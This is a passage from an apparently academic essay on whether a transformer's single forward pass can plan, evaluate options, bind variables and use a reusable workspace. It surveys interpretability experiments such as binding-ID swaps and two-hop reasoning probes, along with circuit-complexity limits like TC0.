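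Huang and colleagues' use of multi-token prediction was important. This method trains a model to predict several future tokens at once through separate outputs, though the model still uses only the next-token output when it writes. In the small model, the token after B is always the goal, and the goal is always just before the final position. Training the model to predict the goal therefore teaches the first layer to copy the previous token. Ordinary next-token training initially pushes the first layer away from copying it, because the answer, B, is never in that position.

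This made a great difference on larger maps. With two paths of five places each, a model trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy after training on half a million examples. A model trained in the ordinary way stayed at 50%, no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict three tokens solved every test map, while one with ordinary training solved 20%, again the rate for guessing.

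When the eight-layer model chose the first step, its third and fourth layers attended mainly to the goal, whereas the model with ordinary training attended mainly to the start. Attention to the goal fits working backwards, but the researchers averaged the attention weights over eight heads and 544 examples and didn't intervene on them. Their analysis can't exclude work at other positions, such as the extra paths that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their six-layer transformer. Still, the results don't require a comparison, since a model that works back from the goal has only one path to follow.

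Huang and colleagues also trained models on 3-SAT, a problem with no single end point from which to trace a solution. The solver must set seven variables to true or false so that 45 conditions all hold. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model learned to predict seven tokens. The model must therefore use some other method, which may include comparing candidate assignments, but the researchers did not analyse how it solves these problems.

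### A signal for abandoning a route

Deliberation also involves rejecting options. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to give up on one of their own routes if the last step followed a road that doesn't exist, rather than whenever the route looked unpromising.

Their prompts contain only a start and a goal. The model learns a fixed map from example routes and then has to find routes between new pairs of places. For the extra training examples, the researchers took the beginning of a valid route, added one impossible step, and trained the model to produce a special abort token after that step, but not to produce the step itself.

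They also proved that a transformer with a single layer can choose steps and detect impossible ones at the same time. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a road runs from x to y and 0 if not, and let R(x, goal) be 1 if x can reach the goal. Leaving out a small term for the current place, the scores in their construction are:

score of next place = c × [A(current, next) + R(next, goal)]

score of abort token = 3c − 6c × A(previous, current)

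If c is 4, a neighbouring place that leads to the goal scores 8, and a place with only one of these two properties scores 4. The abort token scores −12 after a real road and 12 after an impossible step, which is higher than the score of any place on the map.

To detect an impossible step, the network has to evaluate the previous and current places together, which its feed-forward block does in the construction. Adding one number for the previous place to another for the current place wouldn't work. On the four-road map, the roads A–B and C–E exist, but A–E and C–B don't. The two real roads have the same starting places and destinations as the two missing ones, so the real roads' scores would have the same total as the missing roads' scores, and no threshold could put both real roads on one side and both missing roads on the other.

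Feng and colleagues tested whether trained models work in a similar way. They added an impossible step to valid partial routes on six maps of 300 places, then changed parts of the computation. These are the results for cases in which the goal was still reachable:

| Change after an impossible step | Probability of the abort token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Remove attention to the goal | 0.911 |
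| Remove attention to the previous place | 0.008 |
| Replace the previous place so that the last step is possible | 0.001 |
| Remove the feed-forward block's output | 0.000 |

The abort signal depends almost entirely on whether a road joins the last two places and barely on the goal, so in these cases it isn't an evaluation of where the route leads.

At dead ends, where the current place could not reach the goal, the models still aborted with a probability of 0.72 after the researchers had made the last step possible. This looks more like judging a route by its prospects, but the models may have learned a direct association between certain pairs of places and stopping. Correct training routes never pass through a place that can't reach their goal, so the abort token was the only one the models learned to produce there.

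In either case, the model rejects a single route without comparing it with another. The signal resembles what Sloman called an alarm, a fast mechanism that responds to patterns from many parts of a system and can redirect the whole system. Sloman classed alarms as purely reactive and expected them to be stupid and sometimes mistaken, though trainable. Feng and colleagues' signal was rarely mistaken in the larger models, where between 94% and 99% of aborted routes had no valid way to continue.

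After an abort, a separate program discards the attempt and starts again from the original prompt. It returns the first attempt that passes, so it doesn't compare attempts. With these restarts, the larger models returned valid routes on the maps 98.9% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for models without the abort token. In mazes, where the program accepted any route that the model didn't abort, the share of routes that crossed a wall fell from 22.5% to 13.7%. Routes that ended in the wrong place still made up 20% to 23% of the results, because nothing in the procedure detected them.

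The rule for choosing the next place is closer to a comparison than the abort signal is. It gives every place on the map a score that depends partly on whether that place leads to the goal, and the softmax gives the highest-scoring place the highest probability. Changing the value of R for one neighbour would change that neighbour's score. This is a minimal case of the second mark. The rule is still reactive, like the two-table procedure for the route problem, because it constructs no route. It also does not distinguish between a short route and a long one if both reach the goal.

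### A network that seems to revise its plans

The evidence for evaluation looks stronger in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network keeps an internal state and runs its three layers over that state three times before each move, so the results don't automatically apply to a transformer's single pass. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

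They trained probes to read, for each square on the board, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network's state first contained an obvious but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the network wait five moves at the start, the plans the probes read became more accurate.

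Interventions showed that the plans influence behaviour. The researchers built puzzles with a short and a long route, then changed the network's state to represent the long route as the way to start and the short route's squares as ones the player would never use. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the layer. The same method made the network push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of puzzles. Random changes of similar size worked much less often.

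These interventions changed the plan, not the predicted consequence that should have made the network prefer it. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mainly examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one. Evaluation could produce such revisions, but they could also occur if route segments grow from the boxes and the targets, and those that fail to connect fade. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could leave the plan intact, alter the network's record of whether a box would get stuck, and see whether the network drops the plan.

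### If every evaluation is a reaction

A sceptic could say that looking for evaluation is a mistake, because an evaluation is only another set of reactions. On this view, one part of the network reacts to a representation of D by raising a score, and another part reacts to the scores by suppressing the lower one.

We can accept this and still keep the mark. A chess program compares lines of play even though its components are reactive. Similarly, the moderately trained animal and the overtrained one may both have purely reactive neurons, but only the moderately trained animal's pressing depends on how much it now values the reward.

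The mark therefore reduces to a claim about how the scores depend on outcomes. An option's score has to change when its represented outcome changes, and the effect has to depend on the goal. The mechanism also has to evaluate rival options in the same way. Otherwise, a winner-takes-all network could pass if a representation of food strengthened its "approach" unit and a representation of shelter strengthened its "flee" unit. Each unit would respond to an outcome, but the network would have no common measure for the two. In the toll experiment, adding 2 to a road's recorded toll should lower its score by about the same amount for either road.

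This version of the mark excludes scores that only summarise past results. The training counts in *ALPINE* reflect outcomes because they favour steps that often led to the goal, but they stay the same if the network comes to represent C as a dead end while answering. A thoroughly trained animal is in the same position when it keeps pressing a lever for food that now makes it sick.

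## Testing for variable binding and structured descriptions

To tell which of two roads has the lower toll, a network must keep track of which toll belongs to which road. If it holds B, C, 3 and 5 without linking them, it can register that one road is cheaper but not which one. The third mark of deliberation requires such links. The mechanism must build descriptions whose meaning depends on their parts and on how the parts are arranged, and it must be able to vary a description's format to suit the task.

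Plans need structured descriptions because they have to specify who does what to which thing. "Ann holds the ladder and Bob climbs it" and "Bob holds the ladder and Ann climbs it" involve the same people, object and actions, but if Bob is afraid of heights, only the second is a good plan. To compare the two, a mechanism has to represent the same names in different roles. The format of the descriptions also has to vary, because the next job may need five people and a fallback in case it rains.

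### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

It isn't obvious that a neural network can do this. The simplest way for a network to represent several things at once is to add their vectors, but addition ignores order:

v(Mary) + v(loves) + v(John) = v(John) + v(loves) + v(Mary)

A network that did nothing else could not represent who loves whom.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) made an influential case against neural networks as models of the mind. It contrasted networks of simple units, which pass weighted signals to one another, with "Classical" models, which operate on symbols that combine much as words do in a sentence. One of its main arguments was that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. A Classical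 mind has both abilities because it builds both thoughts from the same parts in the same way, whereas a network with a separate unit for each thought could have one ability without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a Classical system. *Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a theory of thought, because networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a symbol system, in which case they are no alternative to one. Only the first outcome would count against a transformer here. If training has built something like a symbol system into the weights, the transformer has structured descriptions, whatever that means for theories of the human mind.

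O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, divide the Classical position into two requirements. Representations must be made of parts that contribute their meanings to the whole, and processes must be able to operate on the form of a representation while ignoring its content. We can test the second requirement by changing the contents of a description. If an operation treats the description as having parts, it should still work with the new contents.

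### Following a + b through one pass

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, traced binding step by step in a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. They trained it on sequences that assign numbers to letters and then ask for a sum, in which each term may be a number or a letter. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and the sums wrap round at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. For the problem "a=3, b=5, a+b", the model receives these tokens, with padding at random places so that it can't rely on fixed positions:

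a 3 b 5 + a b =

It has to produce 8 at the final position, the equals sign, and it does so in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each number's position attends to the letter just before it and copies in a transformed version of that letter, which works as a label. The position of 3 now has the label for a, and the position of 5 has the label for b. The final position attends to the two terms of the sum and copies in both labels.
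2. In the second layer, the final position looks for numbers whose labels match the ones it has copied. The attention score is highest when two labels come from the same letter, so the final position attends to 3 and 5 and copies them in.
3. The feed-forward block adds the two numbers.

The addition relies on waves. For the numbers n and m, the input to each unit in the block has the form

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

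where k sets how often the wave repeats and α and β shift it. Waves suit sums that wrap round, because counting up by 59 brings each wave back to where it started. When the block combines many units, their waves reinforce one another at the right answer.

The network uses the same addition step for letters and plain numbers. Just before the feed-forward block, the state at the final position is almost the same for "b=3, b+4" as for "3+4". When the researchers gave this part of the network every pair of numbers directly, it got 99.94% of the sums right. The step therefore adds whatever numbers the attention heads deliver, however they were written in the prompt.

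The model also generalized to combinations absent from its training. The researchers removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if they removed 1+3, they also removed c+3 wherever c was 1. They also kept certain letters out of one side of the sum. The model got 99.4% of the removed pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with letters in new positions. For example, after training on 14+b it could answer b+14, which is a small case of the symmetry that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not explain.

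But the symmetry came late in training. The model first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to look up most letters at around step 5,400. Until about step 16,000, however, it kept failing when the letter b was in a position it had not occupied in training. In a second run, the model was late to learn k instead. A program that looked up variables by a general rule would have no such exceptions, so the network apparently had to learn to apply the rule to some letters separately.

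Addition is also an easy test of binding, because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. The vector that reaches the feed-forward block is close to a sum of one vector for each number, so it would be nearly the same for a+b and b+a. The model links each value to its name, but it doesn't have to keep the two terms of the sum apart as the ladder plan keeps the holder apart from the climber. Training the same network on subtraction would show whether it can keep the terms apart.

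### Binding IDs

Large language models have to link names to values in ordinary text too. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They found that sufficiently large models in the Llama and Pythia families attach an abstract tag to each person and a matching tag to that person's country. These tags, which they called binding IDs, link the person to the country without describing either.

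The tags are vectors, and the model combines them with the content by addition. For the pair numbered k,

state at the person's name ≈ f(person) + b(k)

state at the country's name ≈ g(country) + c(k)

where b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose half of the tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, an experimenter should be able to change who lives where by exchanging the tags and leaving the names alone. Feng and Steinhardt took the average state at the second country across many prompts and subtracted the average state at the first. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their contributions cancelled out and left the difference between the tags. They added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, and they did the same for the people. These are the results for a Llama model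 with 30 billion parameters, where a score of 1 means that the model always answered according to the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, which would be very surprising if the swaps had just damaged the model's state. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

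The tags are fairly general. In prompts with three people, the researchers replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. With tags from questions about coloured shapes, the model's accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task and 0.33 for guessing. With tags from a task with longer descriptions of people, accuracy was only 0.47. The researchers also found that the model solved one question-answering task by a different mechanism, so binding IDs are not its only way of linking things.

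The content of a tag may be simple. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a part of the model's state that mainly encodes order, such as whether a box or its contents came first or second in the text, and showed that it affects which things the model links. This result and an earlier one that seems to conflict with it can both be right. Feng and Steinhardt had moved the two people past each other by changing the position information that the model uses when it attends to them, and the model's answers hardly changed. They did not change the states themselves, so a tag that means "second pair" would still be there after the move.

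A label like "binding ID" can also make a mechanism sound more sophisticated than it is. In the 2001 paper, Sloman recalled an old complaint about AI researchers who used words such as "goal" and "plan" merely because their programs had variables with those names. The evidence for binding here is the exchange experiment, which doesn't depend on what the researchers called the vectors.

### What makes a network develop them

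Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when binding IDs appear. Each input had two pairs and a question. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so the network could not answer from memory.

They changed the tag on the question instead of the tags on the pairs. They averaged the network's state at the final token over many inputs that asked about the first pair, and separately over many that asked about the second. Then, when an input asked about Alice, they subtracted the first average and added the second. If the network uses binding IDs, it should now give Bob's attribute. They computed the averages from half of the names and tested them on the other half, so the tags could not depend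 on particular names. In a transformer trained on varied data, the answer switched in 100% of the tests.

The variety of the training data made a large difference. The answer switched only 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words, but nearly always with larger vocabularies. The researchers also trained networks on data in which some words appeared only as names and others only as attributes. When every word had such a fixed role, the rate fell to 44%. Presumably an abstract tag is less useful to a network when the word itself indicates its role.

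They found the same pattern in a second task, in which the network had to continue sequences with the form ABA or ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 words, their intervention changed the rule the network followed in 5% of tests when the network had trained on two rules, and in 95% when it had trained on ten. The networks with the smallest vocabularies first reached high accuracy using word statistics and developed the abstract mechanism only after much more training.

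Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a possible reason for such delays. During training, the signal that increases an attention head's attention to a token is proportional to the attention the token already gets. Early on, heads learn to attend to frequent, easy patterns such as punctuation. If a semicolon's score is 5 points above that of the variable the head needs, the variable gets a weight of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and its learning signal is correspondingly weak. In a small transformer they trained on artificial computer code, attention went first to symbols such as "=" and ";". It then shifted to the variables, and accuracy rose sharply at about the same time.

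Li and Webb found that a network doesn't need attention to develop binding IDs. A plain feed-forward network, which receives all the tokens at once as one long vector, also switched its answer in 100% of tests. They conclude that whether a network develops binding IDs depends mainly on the diversity of the data, not on the architecture.

This result is little evidence of flexible descriptions, though. The plain network's input has 16 fixed positions, so it could not take a longer list. In every input of the binding task, the first pair occupied the same two positions, so the tag might mean no more than "look in the second place". This still counts as binding, because the place stays the same when the name or attribute changes, but it falls far short of a system of symbols that can be arranged in any way.

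The findings on diversity also suggest that a test of a large language model could mislead. In "the dog bit the postman", who did what can almost be guessed from the words alone, regardless of their order, so the model could answer questions about the sentence without binding anything. An experimenter should use sentences such as "the postman bit the dog", or invented names that have no typical role.

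### Attention as binding and unbinding

There is an older method for putting several bindings into a single vector without losing track of them. Vector symbolic architectures, which researchers developed as models of symbolic thought, link a role to its filler by an operation such as multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. They then add the products. Take these four short vectors:

holder = (1, 1, −1, −1), climber = (1, −1, 1, −1)

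Ann = (1, 1, 1, −1), Bob = (1, 1, −1, 1)

The plan in which Ann holds the ladder and Bob climbs it becomes

holder × Ann + climber × Bob = (1, 1, −1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, −1) = (2, 0, −2, 0)

To find who holds the ladder, we multiply the result by the holder vector, which gives (2, 0, 2, 0). Its dot product with Ann's vector is 4 and with Bob's is 0, so the holder is Ann. If Ann and Bob change places, the plan becomes (2, 0, 2, 0), so the code distinguishes the two plans, which simple addition would not do. Practical systems use vectors with far more entries, so they can store more bindings before the bindings interfere with one another.

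Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, argues that a transformer approximates this. On this view, the keys are roles, the values are fillers, and a query specifies which role's filler to retrieve. The attention weights perform the unbinding, and the residual stream adds up the results. The approximation should be good when the keys for different roles point in very different directions and each query attends to only a few positions.

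We can see why from the softmax. If the right key scores 5 and a wrong one scores 0, the head takes 99% of its output from the right position. If the wrong key scores 4, only 73% comes from the right position, so the head retrieves a blend of the two. Dhayalkar predicts that such interference will make models confuse variables, swap roles and give inconsistent answers to related questions. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it proposes some, such as measuring how well each filler can be recovered as the number of bindings grows.

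The comparison leaves out a difference that matters for planning. An attention head links a key to a value only because both come from the same text position, not by multiplying a role by its filler. Binding IDs also depend on position, since the model adds them to the content. Adding two tagged names together in one vector gives Ann + tag 1 + Bob + tag 2, which is the same whichever name has which tag. Unless a feed-forward block combines them in some other way, such bindings last only while Ann and Bob occupy separate positions. This works well for a situation described in the prompt, which supplies a position for each item, but the prompt supplies no positions for a plan that the model has to invent.

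### Where binding becomes unreliable

Most early experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists and found three ways in which the models retrieve a linked item. Their method was to make the three give different answers. In a short version, the model reads this list:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

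In a separate run, it reads a list in which Ann is second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last position from the separate run into the first one, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer shows what the copied state picks out:

| Mechanism | What the copied state picks out | Answer from the first list |
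|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself | pie |

The effect of the reflexive mechanism looks the same as if the researchers had copied the answer itself. To rule this out, they changed "pie" in the separate run to "cod", which is not in the first list. When they copied the state at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the state one layer later. So the state at the earlier layer was a pointer to an item that the model still had to find in the list. Transformers need such pointers for questions like "Who loves tea?" because the name "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, so the state at "Tim" can't contain any record of tea.

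The researchers then used lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers were items close to the one at the copied position. The researchers could predict the model's behaviour well by adding up three contributions for each item i in the list:

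score(i) = bell curve centred on the position + bonus if i is the lexical match + bonus if i is the reflexive match

The bell curve is wider for items in the middle of the list than for items at its ends. Probabilities from this formula had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that treated all the items as equally likely.

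In a normal run, all three mechanisms point to the same item and support one another, so the 20% figure does not measure how often the model answers correctly. The result does show that retrieval is more like a weighted vote than looking up a variable in a computer's memory, where the address is either right or wrong. As the researchers inserted more irrelevant text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for the early part of the list. A model tracking a 20-part plan is therefore most likely to mix up neighbouring parts in the middle.

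Binding can also fail when tags are too similar. Feng and Steinhardt gave one pair a fixed tag and varied the other's. When the two tags were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing between two answers. The experiment made only the tags similar, so it doesn't test whether the model also confuses similar things, such as two people called Ann. Dhayalkar's account predicts that it will if their keys are alike.

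Nesting is a harder problem than length. In a nested description, the filler of a role is itself a description with roles of its own, as in "Ann expects Bob to ask Carl for the ladder". The experiments on binding IDs and on longer lists used flat groups of two or three items. *Assign and Add* did not test nesting either, because each letter stood for a number, not another letter. With a chain such as a=3, b=a, c=b, the model would have to follow each link before looking for the next, and a fixed number of layers limits how many links it can follow in a single pass.

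Swapping tags inside the model could test for one level of nesting. Suppose a prompt says that in the morning Ann holds the ladder and Bob climbs it, and in the afternoon Bob holds it and Ann climbs. The experimenter would swap whatever tags mark the two times of day and leave the tags for holder and climber alone. If the model has nested bindings, it should now answer that in the morning Bob holds the ladder and Ann climbs it. If only one of the two jobs switches, the model probably stores four separate facts instead of two descriptions with parts.

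### Bindings for situations nobody has stated

Sloman's requirement of compositional semantics covers more than separate links between names and values. The exchange experiments are good evidence that a single pass can form and use such links, at least for short lists, but they are not evidence that it can build the nested structures of a plan or a parse tree. In all of these experiments, the model only had to represent links stated in the prompt. Deliberation also needs links that hold only in a hypothetical situation the model represents.

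A prompt can state a supposition, as in "a=3, b=5. If a were 7, what would a+b be?" The model then has to use 7 while keeping track of the fact that a is really 3. An experimenter could check this by asking about both the real sum and the supposed one, then swapping the tags that mark 3 as real and 7 as supposed. This would be a useful first test, but the prompt would still supply the alternative and a text position where the model can store it.

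In a more demanding test, the model would have to create the alternatives itself. The prompt would describe how strong Ann and Bob are and how well each copes with heights, without giving either of them a job, and the model would have to say who should hold the ladder. The experimenter would first estimate tags for "holder" and "climber" from prompts that do assign the jobs, then look for them in the run where the model has to choose. The tags might transfer, since Feng and Steinhardt could carry tags from one task to another. If the model answers "Ann", a holder tag on her name proves little, because the tag may just represent the answer. The pass would also have to represent the rejected plan, in which Bob holds the ladder and Ann climbs it.

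Flat tags can't show which assignments belong together if the model represents both plans at the same two names, because Ann and Bob each get both a holder tag and a climber tag. The model needs a further tag for each plan, so comparing two ways of assigning the same people to jobs already requires a level of nesting. Comparing routes on a map doesn't, because A–B–H–D and A–C–J–E pass through different places after the start, and a network can keep them apart without tagging either one. A pass that compares routes successfully might therefore still fail to compare two plans that use the same parts in different roles.

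## Testing for a reusable workspace

The fourth mark of deliberation is a reusable workspace, a temporary store that different processes can write to, read, revise and clear, and that can hold contents of varying structure. For example, a person comparing the two ladder plans can imagine Ann on the ladder, clear that scene, and then imagine Bob there instead.

A store may allow some of these operations without the others. Any number of travellers can read a printed timetable, for example, but none of them can revise it. A transformer keeps temporary information in the residual stream and in the cached states, and the two allow different operations:

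| Operation | Residual stream | Cached states |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Every attention step and feed-forward block adds its output | Each position adds its keys and values once |
| Read by several processes | All later layers at the same position can read it directly | Attention heads in the same layer can read them from any later position |
| Revise | A later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one | Impossible |
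| Clear and use again | Possible by cancelling, in whatever layers remain | Impossible, though later positions can ignore old entries |
| Hold varied structures | Depends on how well the model binds values to roles | Depends on the same thing |

Revising the residual stream is awkward because components can only add to it. Suppose the vector at some position is 2 × Lennon + 1 × music, where each word stands for a direction. A later layer can remove Lennon by adding −2 × Lennon, but it first has to detect how much Lennon is there. If it subtracts too little, later layers may still use what remains. The architecture therefore allows a layer to clear old content, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does this.

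### Why a late result can't return to an early layer

The main obstacle to a reusable workspace is that information flows through the layers in one direction. Each layer runs once at each position and has its own weights. In a model with 40 layers, this could happen:

1. At layer 20, a feed-forward block identifies a singer as John Lennon and adds a vector for him to the residual stream.
2. Layers 21 to 40 at that position can read the vector.
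3. Layer 10 can't read it, because layer 10 ran before the vector existed.
4. Layer 10 can't read it from a later position either. Its attention heads use keys and values computed from what entered layer 10 at earlier positions, and Lennon wasn't there yet.
5. If only layer 10 can get from Lennon to his wife, the pass has found the singer but can't use him to answer the question.

An ordinary program needs only one multiplication routine, which it can call repeatedly. A transformer that must multiply twice in a row within a single pass needs a multiplication mechanism at two different depths, and training has to produce both. So the pass can't reuse the mechanisms that operate on the residual stream, even if it can reuse the stream's contents.

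### The spouse of the performer of "Imagine"

Two-step questions are the simplest test of whether a forward pass can use a result it has just produced. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity, and his name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

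Biran and colleagues found that the models identified the bridge entity in their early layers and took the second step in later layers. This order can cause a failure because a model may correctly name Lennon's wife when the prompt names him, but when it has to identify him first, the layers that store the fact may have already run. To test this, the researchers copied states from later layers back into earlier ones, which a normal forward pass can't do. In many cases that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Because they tried many combinations of layers, this doesn't show that any one layer held the missing fact, but it does show that some of the failures happened because of where the fact was stored, even though the model contained it.

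*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar handover in another trained model. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from a middle layer to see which words that state makes most likely. They read the bridge entity at the words for the first relation ("performer", in our example) and the final answer at the words for the second ("spouse"). After layer 5, the probability of the relation word fell at the second position, while that of the answer rose.

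The bridge entity also has to be in a form that the second step can use. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" can get from A to C only if it is also trained on examples in which B leads to B. B is an output in the first fact and an input in the second, and without those examples, nothing in the training forces the network to represent the two alike.

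Experiments with looped transformers support the same conclusion. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers more than once, so a result from the end of the first loop can return to the start of the block, which seems necessary to overcome the obstacle above. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested such models on questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. Looped and standard transformers both answered almost none of them correctly. The researchers then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the vector the model would receive if the name had been in the text. When they trained these models only to predict answers, two of the three versions got nearly every question right. When they trained them to predict every token, as is normal for language models,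 accuracy rose and then declined. A workspace therefore needs a format that its processes share, as well as a way to return results to earlier layers, and ordinary training may not preserve such a format.

Ordinary training can also fail to produce two-step reasoning even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. In seven short sentences, the researchers gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording or answer format didn't help.

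Larger commercial models do much better on two-step questions about well-known facts, but a right answer doesn't show that the model took two steps. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" might activate a general idea of Frenchness, which might combine with "capital city" to give Paris without the model identifying France and then looking up its capital. To rule this out, researchers have to change the bridge entity, in this case France, inside the model.

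### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this in three of Anthropic's Claude models. They first needed a way to find concepts that a model was using but not saying. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector h at a middle layer would change the vectors that leave the last layer, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

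J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result ranks the words that h generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the combinations of a few of these directions.

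When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

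Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", worked about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it contained some "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

This may not hold for other models or easier questions. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three reviews that Anthropic invited. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspected the questions were too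 easy and pairs such as France and Paris were closely enough related to allow the champagne shortcut. He still thought the paper had shown that models have a working memory for intermediate results.

Some of the best evidence for that comes from arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answered 49 in a single pass. All three values rose in the lens's ranking through the middle layers, but 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the values affected the answer at the same depths. The residual stream therefore held a series of results, each of which the model used to compute the next. This doesn't show that the model cleared 21 before it wrote 42, since 21 could drop in the ranking and still be in the residual stream. Nanda failed to reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen,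 though he thought experimental error or the weaker model might be the reason.

### How far a fixed number of layers can go

A model can have a suitable process at each depth for a chain of two or three steps, but it eventually runs out of layers as chains get longer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), which proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

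The class TC0 is defined by circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some constant depth can solve it for inputs of every length, while the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates can count, so a few levels of them can add or multiply long lists of numbers, which is enough to compute an attention head's weighted average or a feed-forward block's output. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels in the circuit, and a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth, however long the text is.

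The theorem assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers, measured in bits, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Logarithmic growth is enough to give every position its own number. With unlimited precision, the transformer could pack any amount of information into one number, and the theorem would not apply. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so they meet the assumption.

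We need a second class, NC1, to say which problems this excludes. Its circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but the circuits' depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains everything in TC0. Most complexity theorists think it contains more, but nobody had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem, so they stated its consequences conditionally. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest problems in NC1 at every length. These problems include tracking the positions of five cups through a list of shuffles and evaluating a logical formula with any depth of nested brackets. Under the same assumption, no such transformer can correctly determine whether a route joins two places on maps of every size.

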